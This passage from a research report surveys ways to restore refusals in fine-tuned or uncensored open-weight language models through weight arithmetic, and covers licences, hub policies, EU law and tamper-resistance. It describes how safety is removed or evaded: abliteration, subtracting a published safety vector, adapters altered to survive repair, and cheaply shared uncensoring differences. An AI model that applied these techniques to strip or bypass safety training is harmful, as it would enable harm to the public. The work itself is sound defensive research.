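Adding a whole weight difference to a model can damage its other abilities. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Its safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 68.3 to 20.0 and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the selected part of the difference to the original model, AdvBench again reached 98%, and the other two scores were almost unchanged from the original model's, at 68.5 and 81.9.

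The next table compares the method with RESTA on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. BLEU measures how closely an answer matches a reference text, and the refusal rates are for AdvBench.

| Fine-tuning task | Measure | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | Accuracy | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| | Harmful requests refused | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Sorting questions by topic | Accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
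| | Harmful requests refused | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical answers | BLEU | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 11% | 91% | 99% |

RESTA did far worse here than in its own paper. It did better on Qwen2.5 7B, where the news version kept its accuracy and refused 99% of the requests. The large losses on Llama suggest that the vector was too strong or too broad for that model, and tuning the strength for each model might have helped. The paper's wording also implies that its fine-tuning data included harmful examples, so the damage was not purely accidental.

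LSSF describes its safety directions as isolated from general ability, a separation that Ponkshe and colleagues failed to find. The repair can work even if that claim is wrong, as long as adding the selected part does less harm than adding the whole vector.

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, shorten the vector more crudely. They take a harm vector, which is a safety vector with its sign reversed, set all but its largest entries to zero, and subtract the result from the model's weights. A second step pushes the activations towards those of safe answers while the model runs, so a host that saves only the edited weights would lose this step.

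Their tests used two aligned models that had not lost their refusals, so they measured whether the method strengthened existing safety. On AdvBench, the harmful-answer rate fell from 19.8% to 6.2% for Llama 2 7B and from 61.0% to 24.2% for Mistral 7B. Subtracting the trimmed vector, without the second step, lowered the rate in all ten combinations of model and test, while subtracting the whole vector raised it slightly in nine of them. This is hard to reconcile with RESTA, which got good results by adding a whole vector, although RESTA's models had lost some of their safety, unlike these.

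### A different correction for each adapter

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) doubt that one vector can repair every model. They trained ten adapters for each of eight subjects, such as medicine and law. They then trained a second version of each adapter with safety examples mixed into the data. Subtracting the first version from the second gives the correction that would make that adapter safe. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corrections for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, so they were almost unrelated.

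The evidence against a shared vector has two weaknesses. First, separate training runs may produce adapters with low similarity even when they teach nearly the same thing, since an adapter and its own safer version had a similarity of only 0.21. Second, the adapters ran on pre-trained models, which had no refusals to restore. Teaching refusal from scratch may require more varied changes than recovering a refusal that the weights still partly contain.

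Neural weight translation trains a network to convert an unsafe adapter's matrices into safer ones. It combines two translators. One makes small changes and keeps the adapter's expertise. The other makes large changes and tends to turn every adapter into nearly the same generic one. A small third network sets how much of each translator to use for each matrix.

Translating the adapters lowered the average harmful-answer rate from about 70% to 13% on seven pre-trained models with up to 72 billion weights. Adapters trained with safety data from the start had a rate of 1.4%. The translated adapters gave answers about 88% similar to the originals' and lost 3.7 points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for those trained with safety data. Deliberate attacks still drew harmful answers on 28% to 33% of prompts by one judge's count, down from 72% to 89% before translation.

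A host that uses the translator needs no training data, but its developer needs many pairs of adapters and has to train a new translator for each base model. The published translators are for pre-trained models, so a host with a chat model would need a different one.

### A survey of public derivatives

The repair studies above mostly used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi studied models that other people had published. They found about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on a public hub and narrowed these to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. They then used a language model to score how well each model card described the task, the method, the data and safety. They reviewed the highest-scoring cards by hand and chose a varied set. The models they ended up testing were derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B.

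This selection favours well-documented models, as Han and Takahashi acknowledge. An uncensored checkpoint uploaded with an empty model card would probably never enter the sample. The averages therefore cannot show how common it is for models on the hub to have lost their refusal behaviour.

Each model received a score from 0 to 100 on four measures, where higher is better. The eight Llama derivatives scored on average 4.9 points lower than the aligned model on harmful requests and 4.8 points lower on requests for help with cyberattacks. But one of the eight is the pre-trained Llama, which never had chat training. Without it, the average drops are 3.1 and 0.6 points. The four Qwen derivatives were slightly safer than their aligned model but scored 20 points lower on accepting harmless requests, so fine-tuning can evidently also make a model refuse too often.

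Their repair, the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), finds a safety direction by comparing the aligned model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then amplifies what certain weight matrices write along that direction. The change has rank one in each matrix, so it fits in a small adapter that a host can load onto any derivative of the same base model and later remove. The table compares SDA with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which steers activations while the model runs. The last three rows are averages over the eight Llama derivatives after repair.

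| Version | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Derivatives, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

In this comparison, RESTA improved safety without making the models refuse more harmless requests, and its average over the four measures matches SDA's. SDA leads on harmful requests by only 2.6 points, and it had an advantage because its direction came from other prompts in the same benchmarks as the test prompts.

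The scores are also noisy. Three language models judged every answer by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. With a single judge, SDA's measured safety gain could become a loss. The knowledge scores are so low, even for the aligned model, that they would hardly show any damage.

The side effects are easier to see in larger models. On four derivatives of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, SDA improved the score on harmful requests by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and the knowledge score by 2.5. The average over the four measures fell slightly. Three of the small Llama derivatives also had a lower overall score after the repair, so a host has to test each model separately.

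### When someone removed the refusals on purpose

Most of this evidence concerns accidental drift, in which a developer trains a model for something useful and the model loses some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Deliberate removal could be harder to repair for two reasons. The loss is usually larger, so a coefficient chosen for drift may be too small. Whoever removed the safety training may also have edited the weights directly, and a safety vector obtained through fine-tuning may not necessarily point in the opposite direction to that edit.

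Arazzi and colleagues tested their translator on 14 adapters from a public hub, including five made to remove refusals. The harmful-answer rate fell from 80% to 42% for one of those five and from 78% to 58% for another. Across all 14 adapters, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, though two adapters got slightly worse. The share of empty or broken answers stayed just under 3%, so the improvement did not come from damaging the models.

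However, the researchers loaded the five refusal-removing adapters onto pre-trained models, which had no refusals to remove, rather than onto the chat models the adapters were made for. The test therefore shows that the translator can add some refusal to an adapter from an outside source, but not that it can repair an uncensored chat model.

Han and Takahashi come closer to that case because they kept each derivative's own weights. Among their larger models, with 8 and 27 billion weights, uncensored checkpoints generally improved less than safety-oriented ones. This may be partly because, for these models, SDA adds back only 40% of what the aligned model's matrices write along the safety direction. If an uncensored checkpoint's maker had deleted everything along a similar direction, most of it would still be missing after the patch.

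One of the small Qwen derivatives tested had apparently been trained on harmful data. SDA raised its score on harmful requests by 4.6 points but lowered its acceptance of harmless ones by 4.2. When ordinary instructions were used as the harmless examples for finding the direction, both measures rose instead, by 1.6 and 4.5 points. Before SDA, the model's safety score was only 2.7 points below that of the aligned Qwen, so there was little safety to restore.

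The scores of the small Llama derivatives are also puzzling. One derivative, whose refusals had been deliberately removed, scored only 1.9 points lower than the aligned model on harmful requests, while another, trained to call software functions, scored 5.7 points lower. Either the removal worked badly or the scoring missed much of its effect. The second explanation is plausible because the judges disagree so often.

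The LSSF experiments fall between the two cases, since they probably mixed harmful examples into useful training. The fine-tuned Llama models refused only 4% to 11% of the AdvBench requests, and the repair raised the refusal rate to at least 99%. This is the most encouraging result for a severely damaged model. But the safety vector also came from fine-tuning on harmful examples, so the repair may have matched the damage unusually well.

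In some cases a host needs none of these methods. If an uncensored checkpoint contains no other useful training, the host can go back to the aligned checkpoint. If a developer has fine-tuned the uncensored checkpoint $\theta_U$ for a useful purpose, and both it and the aligned checkpoint are available, the host can subtract the exact uncensoring difference:

$$(\theta_U + \delta_{\text{task}}) - (\theta_U - \theta_A) = \theta_A + \delta_{\text{task}}$$

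This removes the uncensoring without needing to estimate a safety vector. The fine-tuning itself may still have weakened refusal, so the host has to test the result as it would any other merge.

### Who can use a repair

Repair suits someone who wants a safe model and controls the copy that people use, such as a company that offers a fine-tuned model through a website. The company's users can send prompts but cannot change the weights. Another example is a developer who builds on a public derivative without access to its training data.

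It offers no protection against someone who has the weights and wants the refusals gone. If $\theta$ is the unsafe model and the host publishes $\theta + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$, anyone with the vector can undo the repair:

$$(\theta + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}) - \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta$$

Someone who wants the unrepaired model may not need the vector, because they can download that model if it is still online. Publishing the vector also creates a new risk, since subtracting it from an aligned checkpoint could weaken that checkpoint's refusals. Han and Takahashi warn about the same misuse of their adapters and recommend controlling who gets them.

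A publisher can also alter an adapter in advance to resist repair. Arazzi and colleagues altered one so that it would still be unsafe after their translator processed it. With the translated adapter, the model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% when the same adapter was translated without the alteration. The alteration left a trace in the weights because it pointed away from the correction that the translator would have made. But detecting that trace requires a copy of the adapter from before the alteration, which a host that receives only the finished file would not normally have.

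## Licences, hub rules and law for published differences

In 2023, groups of researchers began publishing weight differences without the full weights, for licensing reasons unrelated to refusals. Meta had released LLaMA, the first of the Llama models, under a non-commercial licence that restricted who could have the weights, so posting a fine-tuned version would also have given away Meta's model.

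### Publishing a difference without its base

Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford, was built from Meta's LLaMA. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) limited the model to academic research, partly because it inherited LLaMA's non-commercial licence. According to the commit history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), the team uploaded a weight difference a month later. Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* explains that users had to convert Meta's weights to a standard format and then run a script that combined them with the difference to produce a working model.

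LMSYS did the same with Vicuna, another chat model based on LLaMA. According to its release notes, it published the first version as "delta weights" to comply with the LLaMA licence. The *Vicuna Model Card* warns that nobody can use the file directly. The European Open Source AI Index lists a third case, StableVicuna.

The published file alone does not reveal either checkpoint. But anyone who also had the finished Vicuna could subtract the difference to recover LLaMA, so the method protected Meta's weights only as long as nobody published the finished model.

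Subtraction left other restrictions in place. Tatsu Lab put a non-commercial licence on the difference itself. Stanford CRFM's second reason for banning commercial use was that the training data came from an OpenAI model, and subtracting Meta's weights doesn't change where the data came from.

Publishing weight differences instead of complete models became less necessary once Meta relaxed its terms. For example, LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5* is a complete model made from Llama 2 and published under the Llama 2 licence.

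In 2023, a weight difference was of little use to someone without access to LLaMA. Most of the models in the studies above are much easier to get than LLaMA was then. The publisher of an uncensoring difference can upload just a small file, and users can download the aligned checkpoint from its developer.

### What the licences cover

Three licences that developers use for popular open-weight models treat removed refusals very differently.

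| Licence | Sharing modified versions | Terms that bear on removed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Community License | Allowed, with a copy of the licence, a notice and "Llama" at the start of the model's name | The use policy bans many harmful uses, and also bans intentionally removing safety measures |
| Gemma terms of use, as applied to Gemma 3 | Allowed, if the publisher passes on the use restrictions and marks modified files | The use policy bans attempts to get around safety filters |
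| Apache 2.0, used for Qwen3 and Mistral 7B | Allowed, with a copy of the licence and a notice of changes | None |

None of the three mentions weight differences or adapters by name. Google's terms come closest, because they define derivatives to include modifications of Gemma and models made by transferring patterns from its weights. Meta's licence covers derivative works and modifications in general terms. A merged checkpoint easily fits either description, but a file that holds only the weight difference is a less obvious case because it contains no usable copy of the original model.

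This gap may not matter much in practice. People need the base model both to calculate a difference and to apply it, so makers and users normally have a copy under the developer's licence. The use restrictions would then apply to them even if the difference file were not a derivative work. It is less clear how far a licence can bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to any terms, partly because whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

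Removing refusals from a model released under Apache 2.0 does not breach the licence. Using the resulting model to commit a crime does not breach it either, but is still illegal.

### Enforcement

A ban in a licence works only if the developer or a host enforces it. According to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026), Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress a refusal direction. These figures suggest that licences have not kept such models off the hub, but they don't measure licence breaches, because many of the models may come from bases with permissive licences.

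Hosts sometimes enforce another party's terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model partly because its political purpose violated the terms of separate software behind it. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed online, so a publisher could not have predicted the result by reading the terms.

### How Hugging Face records a model's ancestry

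To find the right base to subtract, an assessor usually starts with the model's page. The page takes the model's lineage from the `base_model` field in the model card, the file that describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, this field holds the hub name of one parent, or a list of parents for a merge. The hub then infers whether the model is an adapter, a merge, a fine-tune or a quantized version (one stored at lower precision), unless the uploader sets the relationship by hand.

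The uploader supplies the record of a model's parent, sometimes using software that fills in part of the model card automatically. The record can be missing, because Hugging Face does not require a card to publish a model (*LLM Course documentation*). Other people can suggest corrections. In *Add base_model metadata*, the staff member davanstrien proposed a missing entry for someone else's model, and the owner accepted it. The documentation does not describe any check of the stated parent against the weights.

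The four relationships also fit weight arithmetic poorly, because a full difference is not a fine-tuned model, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. For a merge, the list of parents omits the scaling coefficients and their signs, so a model with a safety vector added and one with it subtracted could list the same two parents. The field also names the parent model but not its revision, even though a developer may replace the files under the same name. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, tells publishers of adapters to document the exact base revision and the chat template, both of which an assessor needs.

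A model card that correctly names the parent model is still useful because it tells the assessor which checkpoint to try first. A card that names the wrong parent wastes time, but the assessor can fairly easily show that it is wrong by subtracting the weights if the real parent is public. If the card names no parent, the assessor has to guess.

### What the hub's content rules say

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content based on the harm it does. The restricted categories include sexual content involving minors, terrorist content, harassment and violations of privacy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. None of these clauses bans a model for lacking refusals,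 and the thousands of abliterated models on the hub suggest that Hugging Face does not interpret them as banning such models.

A newer Hugging Face rule comes closer. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. The version ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*) requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this as a duty on Australian users, but eSafety says it applies to all account holders. eSafety's account is more reliable because it negotiated the change.

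How the duty applies to an uncensored text model is open to interpretation. Refusal is one of the safeguards against pro-terror material, so a publisher who removes all refusals and adds no other protection would have trouble naming any steps they took. A publisher who removed only refusals about software security, and tested that the others still worked, would have a much stronger case. The quoted clause does not define "appropriate steps", and it covers only two kinds of harm, so a model that gives instructions for making illegal drugs would fall outside it.

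Hugging Face can disable access to a file or suspend the account that uploaded it. According to eSafety, if the company learns of a breach of its new terms, it must enforce them or risk action under Australian law. The content policy also gives the company wide discretion. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas (2026) lets it moderate other types of content as machine learning develops. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* relays an October 2026 report that Hugging Face had removed a modified version of the open model GLM-5.3 for violating the content policy. The article doesn't specify which rule was broken or how the model had been modified, so it is weak evidence of a stricter approach to uncensored models.

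Removing a file from one hub has limited effect, because people who have already downloaded it keep their copies, and a difference or adapter of a few megabytes is easy to host elsewhere.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers have to keep technical documentation, for example, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, and the Commission uses training compute as an indicator of this. With $C_{\text{mod}}$ for the compute spent on the modification and $C_{\text{orig}}$ for the compute that trained the original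 model, the test is

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models) and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. Regardless of compute, a company also counts as the model's provider if it builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU after the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market.

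The guidelines do not specifically discuss weight arithmetic, so applying them to it here is this report's own analysis. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which puts the threshold at $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Adding a difference takes one multiplication and one addition per weight.

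| Modification of Llama 3.1 8B | Operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ | 500,000 |
| Adding a finished weight difference | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 15 trillion |

A modifier would have to train this model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Someone who removes its refusals by arithmetic on its weights stays far below the threshold, even if the compute used to produce the weight difference also counts.

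The compute threshold is a poor indicator for changes that remove refusals. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but removing refusals needs almost none and can still raise the harmful-answer rate a great deal, as it did in Ma and colleagues' merges. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, and the guidelines are not binding, so a regulator could in principle argue that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. This would be hardest to argue for the small models in most of these studies, which are unlikely to count as systemic risks.

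Even a modifier who does become a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting what changed. Modifiers who fall below the threshold are still subject to other laws. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that the Commission is examining claims that Hugging Face gives access to tools for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Commission pointed to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That case concerns image generators, but it shows that regulators can approach the host instead of the person who changed the weights.

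### Making weights harder to change before release

A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, so any technical protection has to be in place beforehand. One approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains less by removing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pre-training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

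Filtering pre-training data is a fairly good defence against weight differences that remove safety training. Such a difference adds little knowledge, so it could make a filtered model willing to discuss a pathogen without making it well informed. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't be applied to existing models, and it covers only the subjects the developer chose to filter.

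Weight arithmetic also weakens any defence whose strength is measured by the training steps needed to undo it. The first attacker has to do the training, but can then subtract the original checkpoint from the result and publish the difference. Anyone else with the same model can download the difference and add it to their copy without any training. A defence that makes tampering take a hundred times as much training therefore hinders only the first attacker.

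*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) aims at the arithmetic itself, by deliberately reordering a model's neurons before release. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons in a feed-forward layer, and $\phi$ is the function that each neuron applies to its input, then

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\phi(PW_1x)$$

The developer publishes $PW_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$ in place of $W_1$ and $W_2$. The method also rescales the attention weights so that the changes cancel out when the model runs. The protected model behaves as before, but its weights no longer line up with those of related models, so a weight difference made for a related model changes the wrong neurons. In tests on image classification, image generation and text classification, merging a protected model with others severely damaged the result.

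Those tests did not include refusal, and the defence would stop only differences made from a different checkpoint. Someone who downloads the protected model can uncensor that copy, subtract the original and publish a difference that works on every other copy. An attacker with a related unprotected model could also try to match the neurons of the two models and restore the old order. Honest users would also be unable to use adapters and repair vectors made for earlier releases on the protected model.
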